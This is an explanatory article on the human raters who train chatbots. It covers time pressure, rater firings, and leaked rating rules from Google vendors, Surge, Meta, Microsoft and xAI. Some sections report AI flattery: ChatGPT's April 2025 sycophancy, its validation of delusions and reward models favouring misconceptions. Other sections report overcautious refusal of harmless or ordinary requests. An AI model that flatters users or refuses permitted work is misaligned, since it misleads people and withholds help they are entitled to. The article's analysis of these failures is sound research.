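Supervisors can pressure raters to work faster without setting a time limit. According to a Digitive worker, the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because they didn't have the project yet. The worker's account doesn't make clear whether the man worked for Google or for a vendor competing for its business. A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that supervisors at first put quality ahead of speed, but later just wanted the worker to get the numbers done. Even a complete copy of the guidelines wouldn't reveal a change like this, because the written standard of accuracy could stay the same while managers stopped enforcing it.

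Raters can sometimes skip or escalate a task when its AET is too short. More than 60% of the workers in the survey did this at least occasionally, and 33% did it frequently every week. These are probably the longest and hardest tasks, which may then go to the raters most willing to rush.

Raters can also get into trouble for working too fast. On OpenAI's projects, an unusually quick turnaround is one of the signs that a contractor has used AI, according to IBTimes Australia. This may discourage the most careless work, but a rater could get around it by waiting a few minutes before submitting a finished task.

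### How much checking fits into the time

Reading alone uses up much of a short limit. At about 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, two 500-word answers take 4 minutes and 10 seconds to read. A rater with a 15-minute timer has 10 minutes and 50 seconds left. If the two answers contain 20 checkable claims, that is about half a minute for each. A rater given three minutes for one 500-word answer has 55 seconds left after reading it, or between five and six seconds per claim if the answer contains ten.

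A rater has (*T* − *W*/240) / *n* minutes per claim, where *T* is the limit in minutes, *W* is the number of words and *n* is the number of checkable claims. The table applies this formula to the reported limits, assuming 500 words and ten claims per answer and two answers per GlobalLogic task.

| Reported limit | Answers | Left after reading | Per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (Bard, shortest deadline) | 1 | 55 s | 5.5 s |
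| 5 minutes (Bard, Curtis's example) | 1 | 2 min 55 s | 17.5 s |
| 10 minutes (GlobalLogic) | 2 | 5 min 50 s | 17.5 s |
| 15 minutes (GlobalLogic, later timer) | 2 | 10 min 50 s | 32.5 s |
| 30 minutes (GlobalLogic, earlier timer) | 2 | 25 min 50 s | 77.5 s |

Halving the timer from 30 minutes to 15 cuts the time left for checking by 58%, because reading still takes just as long. The rater also has to choose scores and write any comments in that remaining time. Some tasks involve more reading. Cox reported that a rater on Project Lily may have to read a whole conversation before judging the answers.

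Raters don't need to look up every claim, because they already know some of the facts and the Bard guidelines asked only for a quick search. If one search takes 45 seconds, the 15-minute timer allows 14, which is plenty for two answers with a few doubtful claims. The three-minute deadline allows only one, which a rater will naturally use to check the claim that looks most likely to be wrong.

Three minutes is much more reasonable for a short answer. A rater can read 100 words in 25 seconds, which leaves more than two and a half minutes to check perhaps two claims. Alba's article doesn't say how long the answers were, so we can't tell from it whether Google's shortest deadline was too short.

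### Ed Stackhouse's letter and the fired raters

On May 15, 2023, Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater in North Carolina, wrote to the two senators leading a hearing on the risks of AI. He warned that raters often had too little time to evaluate longer responses. *Raters helped train Google's AI* quotes him as writing that raters' exploitation "could lead to a faulty and ultimately more dangerous product".

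Stackhouse, Curtis and four other Appen raters lost their jobs on May 31, after nearly a year of pushing for better pay and conditions. Appen cited "business conditions", though the workers told Alba that they had just received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours. On June 14 their union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) names Google and Appen as joint employers, which would make Google answerable for the dismissals too. Google called the dispute a matter between the workers and Appen. On June 23 Appen told the six that it would reinstate them with back pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

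Such a case can take months, but Appen reinstated the six after nine days, before any ruling. The reinstatements therefore don't establish that it had fired them for speaking out, although the bonus offers make its explanation hard to believe. A ruling wouldn't have settled the question about time either, because the charges concerned retaliation, not Bard's deadlines.

In September Stackhouse drove to Washington to speak to lawmakers. He said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate, since a rater who had read a 500-word answer containing ten claims would have just under 50 seconds left to check each claim. Verdict reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic, about the working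 conditions of people who label data and rate responses.

Google later ended all its contracts with Appen, effective March 19, 2024. At least 2,000 workers in the US and Canada stood to lose work, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). The union did not attribute the decision to the letter or the reinstatements.

### The dispute over automatic flags

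Stackhouse told Alba that raters who took their time were "getting flagged by a type of AI". In his September statement, he said the system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, which meant no paid work for days or weeks. Raters could release a task that allowed too little time, but too many releases could also lock them out. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

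Both sides may have been partly right. A simple script can lock any account whose average time passes a threshold, and a rater might call that AI when Google wouldn't. If Appen ran the system, Google may not have known the details. Stackhouse may also have had to guess why the lockouts happened. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear.

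The lockouts themselves are plausible. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and the report describes automated systems that flag workers who miss their vendors' targets. But those workers came from 28 vendors, and the targets covered quality as well as speed. A lockout notice from Appen that stated the reason would be much stronger evidence than Stackhouse's account or Google's denial.

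### Research on speed, fatigue and ratings

The workers' accounts can't show how much hurry or fatigue worsens ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) address a related question in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, but they only propose a test and report no results. They hypothesize that sustained stress or distress changes which answers raters prefer. They use "state" to mean things like mood and attention, so exhaustion after a day of five-minute tasks would count. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from tasks in which raters compare answers.

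They show mathematically why an effect would matter if it exists. They take the usual reward-model formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and let both answers' scores depend on the rater's state. The training data then reflect this chance averaged over the raters' states.

If raters' states vary randomly and push their judgments in different directions, the effects largely cancel out as the developer collects more ratings. They don't cancel out if most raters are in a hurry most of the time. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B contains a well-hidden error. Unhurried raters choose A 80% of the time, but hurried raters miss the error and choose A only 50% of the time. If hurried raters supply 90% of the ratings, A wins 53% of the comparisons. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 53%.

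Shared conditions can also lead raters to make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, *n* raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of just 0.05, a hundred raters provide as much information as about 17 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the problem, because raters who all miss the same error agree with one another.

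Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would examine publicly available chatbots for a pattern of intense emotional validation, which they suspect strained raters may reward. Even a clear result would show little about factual errors that raters miss. Outsiders would also struggle to study time pressure using existing preference data, because these data seldom include raters' workload, breaks or time on task.

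A developer could test the effect of time limits more directly by planting errors in a set of answers, randomly assigning raters five or twenty minutes per task, and counting how many errors each group caught. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift within each group would help distinguish the effect of fatigue from that of the time limit.

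## Rules on harmful and sensitive content

Companies write topic rules, which apply to a particular subject or kind of content, such as medical advice or hate speech. These rules guide raters on questions they can't settle by looking up a fact, such as whether a joke is insulting or an explanation is too detailed. Google publishes a short version of its rules for Gemini, but most of the detail comes from leaks.

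### Where the rules draw lines

A chatbot can answer a request in full, answer it within limits or refuse it. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* gives mild examples of the first two. If a user asks for a letter about how lower taxes can support communities, Gemini should simply write it. If a user asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, a dangerous internet stunt with laundry detergent capsules, Gemini should explain in general terms what it is and describe the risks, but leave out detailed instructions. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports an example of refusal from a safety document that Surge AI left public. When a user wants medical advice, the chatbot should give a "punt disclaimer", a stock sentence that sends the user to a healthcare professional.

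Under Google's rule, refusing to discuss the Tide Pod challenge is also a mistake. A parent who has just heard the phrase from a child needs to know what it means. Raters who consider only safety will misjudge answers in the middle category, because a refusal looks safer than an explanation.

Under Surge's rules, the wording of a question can decide whether a chatbot should answer it. The chatbot should refuse to tell a user how to break into an office building, but if the user asks how *people* break into office buildings, it can give a "general, high-level explanation" that mentions avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. A burglar can easily switch from one wording to the other, so the refusal does little to stop him. The second answer is safe because it is so general that most people could have guessed it. The chatbot could therefore give the same answer to both questions,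 and an employee who has locked himself out would at least get a reply. One argument for the rule is that a user who chooses the first wording may be planning a break-in, and a helpful reply might encourage him.

Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies digital labour, told Inc. that raters are in a difficult position because they have to tell curiosity from dangerous intent. Surge's ruling removes some of the guesswork by treating the grammar of a question as a sign of the user's intent. Raters can apply this test quickly, but it will often be wrong.

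A short story about the same burglary reveals no more than the general explanation does if the thief slips in through an unlocked side door. But if he describes, tool by tool, how to defeat a particular lock, the story contains instructions that are as usable as they would be outside fiction. A fictional setting matters more when the objection is to what an answer depicts, since a murder in a detective novel harms nobody. Under its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google considers artistic use, among other factors, when it evaluates an answer, but gratuitous violence is off limits "whether real or fictional". A rater therefore needs literary judgment as well as safety judgment to decide whether a bloody scene serves the story.

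Surge's document also says that a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing all gay people of pushing an agenda, but can tell a joke about gay people if the joke is neither insulting nor likely to put them at risk. Surge reasoned that the user "could be looking for inoffensive humor", such as a joke about straight and gay French fries. That joke plays on two meanings of "straight" and makes no claim about gay people, whereas the essay would attribute one motive to all of them. Many real jokes fall between these two examples. A joke about how well gay men dress relies on a flattering stereotype, and two conscientious raters could easily disagree about whether it insults anyone.

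### Repeating what the user supplied

Google says that if someone uploads an article and asks for information from it, Gemini should provide it "without inserting new information or value judgments". A faithful summary may therefore have to include an insult quoted in the article. A rater who counted every offensive word as a violation would penalize Gemini for an accurate summary.

Under GlobalLogic's guidelines of April 2025, an answer that repeated a user's offensive content did not violate the safety rules, but one in which the model generated such content did, according to the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprinted. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, described this as a loosening, telling the Guardian that the model previously could not use racial slurs at all but could now repeat one if the user had typed it first. Her project, Fraizer reported, trained Google's AI to filter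 out hateful and violent content, so she was well placed to notice the change.

There is a good case for the rule. Someone who pastes in an abusive email and asks for help with a calm reply has already read the abuse, so seeing a line of it again does little further harm. A ban on repetition would hinder translation, proofreading and research on hate speech. The rule is also easy to apply, because a rater can search the user's messages for the offending words without guessing at anyone's motives.

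The rule on repetition is harder to apply when the chatbot changes the words. Suppose a user pastes in a restaurant review that calls the cook a clown. A summary that includes the word repeats the insult, but a French translation replaces it with a new word that means the same thing. If the user asks for a funnier version, the chatbot will probably invent new insults, and the rater has to decide how much of the result came from the user. Google's published guidelines for Gemini don't mention repetition, so they don't help with these cases.

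A rule based on who supplied the words also doesn't account for whether the chatbot agrees with them. "The reviewer calls the cook a clown" and "Yes, the cook is a clown" both repeat the user's word, but only the second joins in the insult. In Google's own example about the moon landing, the test is agreement. If a user asks for arguments that the landing was fake, Gemini should explain that it was real and then present some popular arguments that it wasn't. Gemini supplies those arguments itself, which is acceptable because it attributes them to other people and doesn't endorse them. GlobalLogic's full guidelines may have dealt with agreement separately.

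Google said that its policy on hate speech had not changed. Sawyer could still be right, because a company can keep its policy and change what raters count as a breach. If Google had always meant its ban to cover only what the model came up with itself, the April guidelines would have corrected raters who were applying the ban too strictly, and to those raters the correction would have looked like a new policy.

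Shortly before, in December 2024, Google had revised its public policy on what users may do with its AI tools. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) ends with a clause that permits exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The 2023 version allowed such exceptions only for sexually explicit content. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced that it had added the exceptions but said the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. Both statements can be true if Google had already been making such exceptions without writing them down.

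The December clause cannot be assumed to be the source of the April rule, because the two work differently. The clause depends on the purpose or benefit of the content, while the rule depends on who supplied it. If a user types a slur just to see the chatbot repeat it, the answer would pass the April rule despite having no educational purpose. If a history teacher asks for a sample of wartime propaganda, the purpose is educational, but the April rule would not cover the answer because the chatbot would have to generate the sample. The clause also concerns users' conduct rather than the scoring of answers. At most, it shows that Google was spelling out exceptions at about the time Sawyer noticed her instructions loosening.

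According to Fraizer, the content moderators who apply such distinctions at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97% accuracy but could no longer ask each other too many questions. If 10 of every 100 answers are borderline, a moderator who judges the other 90 perfectly but can only guess at those 10 will get about 5 wrong and score about 95%, below the target. "Accuracy" presumably means agreement with whoever checks her work, so the surest way to reach 97% is to learn how that person tends to judge borderline answers.

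Sawyer had not expected this kind of work. She received no warning and signed no consent form when she started, and neither her job title nor its description mentioned content moderation, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. At one point she was given a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She did not sign it, and GlobalLogic apparently dropped the matter without changing her conditions. If the consent-form exception in the Gemini skip rule covered her project, her refusal to sign should have excused her from such tasks.

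### Surge AI's safety document

Surge's 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", covers medical advice, sexually explicit content, violence, hate speech and many other subjects. Surge wrote in the introduction that most of the changes "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It added that workers who kept marking answers as unsafe when they personally saw nothing wrong with them might well be "misreading the rules or overthinking it".

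A vendor would worry about overcautious raters because their false alarms can outnumber their correct marks when few answers are unsafe. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a rater catches 18 of them but also marks 5% of the 980 safe answers as unsafe. Those 49 false alarms make up about 73% of the answers marked unsafe, and a chatbot trained on those marks will learn to refuse harmless requests. If the rater wrongly marks only 1% of the safe answers, the share falls to about 35%. The problem is much smaller when a developer has deliberately collected risky prompts. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe, a rater who catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the rest will produce 270 correct marks and only 35 false alarms.

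Surge was strict about medicine, though, with a rule that "medical advice is always prohibited/never allowed". Google's published guidelines for Gemini are more permissive, since they rule out medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus or evidence-based practice and could cause serious harm. For a question like the one about lisinopril, the blood pressure drug in Google's instructions for Bard, a Bard rater had to judge the quality of the answer. On a strict reading of Surge's rule, the rater only has to check that the chatbot declined to recommend a dose, which takes seconds and no medical knowledge. This makes the rater's job easy but leaves the user without a dose, even if they wanted only the standard one printed on the leaflet.

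The rule probably doesn't ban all discussion of medicine. Inc. reports that the instructions generally stress professional expertise and consensus in science and medicine, which would be pointless if the chatbot could never discuss medicine. Perhaps the chatbot may explain what lisinopril is for but not tell a particular person how much to take. Raters would then need to know where information ends and advice begins, and a question like "Is 40 milligrams a lot?" could be a request for either.

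As in the office building example, the document lets a chatbot discuss weapons but not give usable detail. A chatbot can't provide instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, but it can discuss how manufacturers make guns, what kinds exist and how they compare.

Under the guidelines, raters should mark an answer claiming that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", not as dangerous content. Le Bonniec argued that leaving this claim off the list of dangers reveals a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking, which expects technology to solve most problems. Inc. also took the ruling to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern. The quoted words don't support such broad conclusions, because they only classify a claim about AI. Surge could apply this rule and still believe that AI is very dangerous. The ruling does keep the claim out of the safety data, so a developer who wanted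 to study how its chatbot discusses the risks of AI would need other data.

Surge unpublished the document after Inc. got in touch. A spokesperson said that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that the examples were "intentionally provocative" because models must learn what danger looks like. The stated age is hard to reconcile with the last update, on July 16, 2024, only a year before Inc.'s report, but Surge may have meant that the first version was much older, which would fit the word "Updated" in the title. It is harder to assess whether the document was only for internal research. Surge wrote the introduction for people who were marking answers and already knew an earlier set of rules, so people were evidently doing this work, though possibly for Surge's own experiments rather than for a customer. Surge has worked for several large developers, but that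 doesn't link any of them to these rules.

### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. According to the version of the story in the Taipei Times (2025), the document defines what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they build and train the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards, as did its chief ethicist.

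These standards are a policy for everyone who works on the chatbots, not instructions for one rating task. Raters may have seen the whole text, an extract or a simplified version. But a contractor would have had difficulty marking something as a violation if Meta's own policy permitted it.

The standards rely largely on examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. Raters can compare an answer with an example more quickly than they can interpret a definition of harm. But most real answers fall between the examples, so raters have to infer the principle that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The examples also don't show which of two acceptable answers is better, so a rater could prefer the more extreme one because it is livelier.

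A sample response also turns vague tolerance into explicit permission. Some passages in Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, as Global News also reported. The usual defence of fiction doesn't apply to this roleplay, because the harm lies in the conversation with the child and not in any information the child might take from it. The passages are difficult to explain as one employee's mistake, because several departments whose job was partly to catch such things had approved the text.

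In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the contents of the leaked document grim but considered documents like it some of the best available evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept it confidential but wished that AI companies were more open about such decisions. The episode supports his case for openness, since Meta removed the passages only after a reporter had read them.

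Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) describes Meta's later, stricter guidelines for chatbot conversations with users under 18, as they stood in September 2025. By then Meta had prohibited sexual content. The chatbot was to refer teenagers who asked about suicide or self-harm to mental health resources. It was to give those who asked about eating disorders a hotline and encourage them to contact a trained counsellor.

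The same guidelines ruled out advice or opinions on sexual health, including puberty, menstrual health, contraception and preventing sexually transmitted infections. The chatbot could not encourage teenagers to use menstrual products or provide information that would help them get an abortion. Martha Dimitratou, who heads the advocacy group Repro Uncensored, told Mother Jones that the rules fit a pattern of censorship across Meta's services. Her group campaigns on the issue, but the rule on menstrual products strongly supports her claim, because school nurses routinely recommend them to girls of 12.

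A broad ban has advantages for a company that has just been in the news for allowing too much. Raters can apply it quickly and consistently, and a chatbot that declines questions about puberty avoids giving an inappropriate answer. But "sexual health" covers both material that almost no parent would want a chatbot to discuss with a child and material from an ordinary biology lesson. A narrower rule would be longer and cause more disagreements between raters.

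To apply rules that depend on age, a rater also has to know the user's age. An answer about contraception could be fine for a 30-year-old woman and a violation for a 15-year-old girl, and a single question rarely shows which one is asking. Unless the task states the user's age or comes from a set of teenagers' conversations, the rater has to guess. Mother Jones warns that the restrictions may inadvertently affect what adults receive too. Guessing could contribute to this if unsure raters apply the stricter rule to be safe.

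### Copilot's image edits

Microsoft's instructions for judging Copilot's image edits differ in that the rating does not cover whether the request was acceptable. Raters check whether each edit follows the request, whether it has unwanted changes or visible defects, and whether the image is strong overall, according to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026). If a user asks for a cup on a table, the cup should be the only thing that changes.

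Besides the line about first impressions, the instructions tell raters to "trust your intuition" about which edit looks better at a glance, Cox reported. This is sensible for judging defects and overall quality, but less so for unwanted changes. Most people will see at once that a cup is floating slightly above the table, even if they can't say that its shadow is missing. But if Copilot has also removed a book from a background shelf, a rater will probably notice only by comparing the edit with the original piece by piece.

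None of the four criteria covers whether Copilot should have accepted the request. Contractors found that many requests were sexual, and some involved photographs of real people who may not have consented. If Copilot refused by returning the photograph untouched, it would preserve every detail and introduce no defects, but it would presumably lose to any competent edit because it didn't follow the request. A toned-down edit would be at a disadvantage for the same reason.

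If raters choose the edit that follows the request more fully in 80% of comparisons, a reward model trained on their choices would score that edit about 1.4 points higher, whether it shows a cup on a table or a sexualized picture of a stranger. Microsoft could correct for this by collecting separate safety ratings or by blocking requests for sexualized images before Copilot makes an edit. This division of work is reasonable in principle, since a person who is good at spotting bad shadows doesn't also have to decide what Copilot may do. But someone else must then make that decision, and one contractor asked on the internal message board who was deciding what Copilot should focus on.

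The pictures don't prove that Copilot's users received these edits. A user normally asks for one edit, but the raters saw two. The same contractor complained about having to judge which "model" had best carried out a sexual request, which suggests that Microsoft was comparing models on prompts that users had sent earlier. If so, some or all of the edits may have existed only for the test. Still, nothing had removed the requests before they reached a rater. Digital Trends points out that the investigation doesn't establish how often uploads reach reviewers or which types of account are affected.

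Raters often didn't know what the next task would contain. One asked for a warning label on unsafe content after opening a set of intrusive photographs, and another "recoiled" from material that promoted anorexia. Prolific, which supplied at least some of the raters, acknowledged in its guidelines that generative AI can expose workers to content that the researchers running a project didn't expect, according to TechSpot. That explanation is less convincing for sexual requests than for a single odd image, because sexual requests came up so often that Microsoft could have expected them and warned raters.

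## Rules on political slant, lecturing and flattery

A style rule tells raters how an answer should sound, whatever its subject. Changing how an answer sounds often changes what it says, though style rules look more innocent than rules on hate speech. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to lose 10 kilograms in the six weeks before a beach holiday. The chatbot gives her a diet plan and adds that she is beautiful at any size and that losing weight this fast can cause gallstones. A rater told to mark down "preachy" answers may object to both the opinion about her looks, which she didn't ask for, and the medical fact, which might change her plan. If enough raters do this, the chatbot will learn to leave out both.

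Whoever writes the rule is therefore making a value judgment about how much a user's irritation matters compared with her chance of learning about a risk. Limiting warnings is often sensible, because people who get one with every answer stop reading them. But a developer that treats the rule as a matter of tone may never think to ask a doctor about it.

### Preachy answers

Google and Meta have both had projects with rules about preachy answers. Business Insider reported in 2025 on documents from such projects, which ran through Outlier and Alignerr, a recruiting platform owned by the data-labelling company Labelbox. Elon Musk's xAI told the raters of its chatbot Grok not to "moralize, preach, or judge".

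The word "preachy" is hard to apply, even though its meaning is clear. Suppose a landlord asks how to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent. One answer lists the legal steps and warns that a court may penalize him if he changes the locks without an order. Another lists the same steps and urges him to think of the tenant's children. A rater who looks for unrequested warnings will mark down both. A better test is whether the landlord would lose information he needs if the chatbot left the sentence out. The warning about the locks passes this test, but the appeal about the children fails because he presumably knows about them already. A decent friend might still mention the children, so a developer that adopts this test is deciding that its chatbot shouldn't act as that friend would.

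If raters only score a preachy answer, training may remove a useful warning along with the lecturing, because a low score doesn't show which sentence was at fault. Raters who rewrite the answer can cut the lecturing and keep the warning, but rewriting takes longer and costs more.

### xAI's instructions for Grok's tutors

xAI calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described their training from internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to review a document that set out ten principles for rating Grok's answers, including "be unbiased" and "do not follow popular narratives uncritically". xAI was still using it in early 2025.

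In the document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It defined wokeness as being "actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice. This is nearly the same as Merriam-Webster's definition of "woke", and it describes something many people would consider a virtue. xAI objected that wokeness had become "a breeding ground for bias".

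The definition doesn't help a rater much, because an answer can be attentive to racial justice and entirely accurate. xAI's list of topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them is more practical. It included "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, and "activism" centred on politics and climate. Tutors had to know how to "spot bias" in answers on these topics.

Much then depends on what counts as raising a topic. Suppose a student asks why so few Black families in American cities got mortgages in the 1930s. The question doesn't contain the word "racism", but an answer that left it out would be wrong, since federal officials graded Black neighbourhoods as hazardous for lending. A sensible tutor would treat the question as raising the topic, though one who had just read a warning about woke ideology might hesitate.

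xAI also gave tutors sample answers and labelled them as shining examples or violations of its principles. Business Insider reports four of its rulings in some detail:

| Subject of the question | xAI's ruling |
|---|---|
| The US "border crisis" | The answer should add context about public criticism of the government's efforts |
| Whether racism can affect white people | The answer should be "a hard yes"; one that described the impact of racism on marginalized groups was a violation |
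| Whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm | The answer should explain that misgendering can be hurtful, but that the scale of harm is very different |
| Disney's "diversity quota" | An answer that said it "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation" was a violation |

Hardly anyone would dispute the ruling on nuclear war. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that he puts similar questions to chatbots and that they always choose the war, so xAI had some reason to include it. The Disney ruling is also partly fair. Grok had claimed to have no personal opinions and then given one, and it had discussed characters and storytelling when xAI thought the question was about Disney's workforce. But xAI described the answer as "manipulative tactics", which seems too strong for what may have been a misunderstanding.

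The ruling on racism is harder to assess without the full sample answer. If Grok discussed marginalized groups but never said whether racism can affect white people, it didn't answer the question, and a rater could mark it down for that without judging whether it was woke. But if Grok said yes and then added context about marginalized groups, xAI penalized it for doing roughly what the border ruling required.

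### Removing one bias or adding another

xAI presented its rules as a way to remove bias. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should also avoid claiming that both sides have merit when they don't. These are good principles, and a left-wing editor could accept them as easily as a right-wing one.

Four workers nevertheless felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One said the idea seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought the training process was designed to filter out tutors with left-leaning views. Another worker, with previous industry experience, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider. The written rules are better evidence than these accounts, because seven people are a small sample of about 1,000 workers and their impressions probably depend partly on their own politics.

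The reported rules told Grok not to bring up racism or climate activism unprompted. An even-handed guideline would also cover subjects such as crimes by immigrants or government waste, but Business Insider reports no such rule. In late 2024 xAI also started a project on "political neutrality", in which workers challenged Grok on subjects like feminism, socialism and gender identity. They had to watch for creeping political correctness, such as the unprompted use of terms like "LGBTQ+". All of these corrections push Grok in the same direction. The reporters may have left out some that didn't, but the reported rules support the workers' charge.

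xAI could reply that a chatbot that starts out leaning left needs a push to the right, just as a driver whose car drifts left steers right. This is a reasonable defence if the company also measures where the chatbot ends up. Suppose Grok starts 3 points to the left on some scale and each round of training moves it 1 point to the right. It is neutral after three rounds and 2 points to the right after five, yet a tutor applying the same rules to one answer at a time would not notice that anything had changed. The reported instructions for tutors don't include a point at which to stop.

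Calling a model "unbiased" also requires a baseline. The xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks told Wired that models should adapt to the user and perhaps lean slightly towards Trump because he had won the popular vote. The public's preferences are one possible baseline, but they don't determine whether a factual claim is true, and the rule against false balance seems to rest on evidence instead. The neutrality project encouraged openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories, and a tutor who followed that instruction too eagerly would soon break the rule against false balance.

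xAI's documents on images raise a similar problem. In Project Aurora, which began in November 2024, tutors looked at eight AI-generated pictures for each prompt and picked at least two of the best matches. Four of the ten sample images were explicitly political, including cats holding Trump 2024 signs and the financier George Soros in hell. Workers said they were told that the images came from users' requests on X, Musk's social network, so the subjects may reflect what people there wanted. Choosing the best picture of Soros in hell doesn't commit a tutor to any view of Soros. But xAI chose which pictures to use as examples, and new tutors could easily take them as a hint about the company's tastes.

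Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, saw xAI's approach as a reaction to companies like Google and a way for Grok to stand out. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, thought xAI seemed to be the biggest company "actively trying to take a political stance". He also said that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on polarizing issues. That weakens the comparison, because rivals' guidelines on these issues might be just as political. Having a chatbot avoid politics so as not to upset advertisers, which Mittelstadt suspects is common, is also a policy choice.

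### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

A chatbot can also adopt the political views of whoever is talking to it. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT behave less like "an overeager political ally". A chatbot that agrees with both socialists and libertarians has no fixed slant. Its answers may average out as neutral, and a test that uses only neutrally worded questions will not detect the problem.

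The same article attributes the habit to training, because users give higher ratings to answers that seem to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it extends well beyond politics. Paid raters may encourage it too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which reward models often scored a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception higher than a more accurate one that contradicted it. Raters who are told only to choose the better answer can therefore end up rewarding flattery.

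Chatbot flattery became widely known as a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A journalist at Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline. It called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and said she had "great instincts". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Every's *How we shape AI and how it shapes us* describes a worse case, in which the chatbot called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

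OpenAI then published an account of what had gone wrong, which Willison compared to the reports engineers write after an outage. OpenAI explained that the scores used to train ChatGPT combine reward signals from several sources. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

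A small change in weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' votes put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the votes have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, or when the votes make up more than a third of the total weight. Raising their weight from 30% to 40% would therefore switch training from favouring the frank answer to favouring the flattering one, even if users' and raters' preferences stayed the same.

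Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its other measurements looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The testers turned out to be right, which is a reason to ask people what is wrong with a model as well as whether they like it.

The harm from flattery can go beyond an entrepreneur's lost savings. Georgetown Law also cites a New York Times investigation that found ChatGPT encouraging users' delusions. Cox noted in his article on Project Lily that lawsuits allege GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides. Even if the courts reject those claims, the lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to teach its raters to recognize flattery.

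### Project Lily's scoring procedure

A rater on OpenAI's Project Lily summarizes what the user seems to want, then compares four of ChatGPT's answers, marks at least three passages that fit or break the instructions, and scores each answer from 1 to 7. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations private, so they evidently didn't expect a contractor to read them.

Writing the summary first makes the rater commit to an interpretation before an appealing answer can influence it. If two raters disagree about an answer to the woman who couldn't face giving a wedding speech, a reviewer can also compare their summaries to see whether they disagree about what she wanted or about how well ChatGPT provided it.

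Scoring four answers gives more information than choosing between two. Four answers form six pairs, so scores of 6, 5, 3 and 3 record five preferences and a tie. The scores also record whether any of the answers was good. If all four flatter the user, a rater who can only choose the best one has to reward flattery, but a Lily rater can give all of them a 2. That advantage disappears if OpenAI trains only on the differences between scores, but it remains if the company uses the scores themselves to measure quality.

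The marked passages help with the problem of the gallstone warning, because they show which words caused a low score. In very short answers, a conscientious rater may have to hunt for something to mark to reach the minimum of three. Cox reported that some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for having a chatbot do their work, and the effort of writing summaries and critiques may be one reason they did so.

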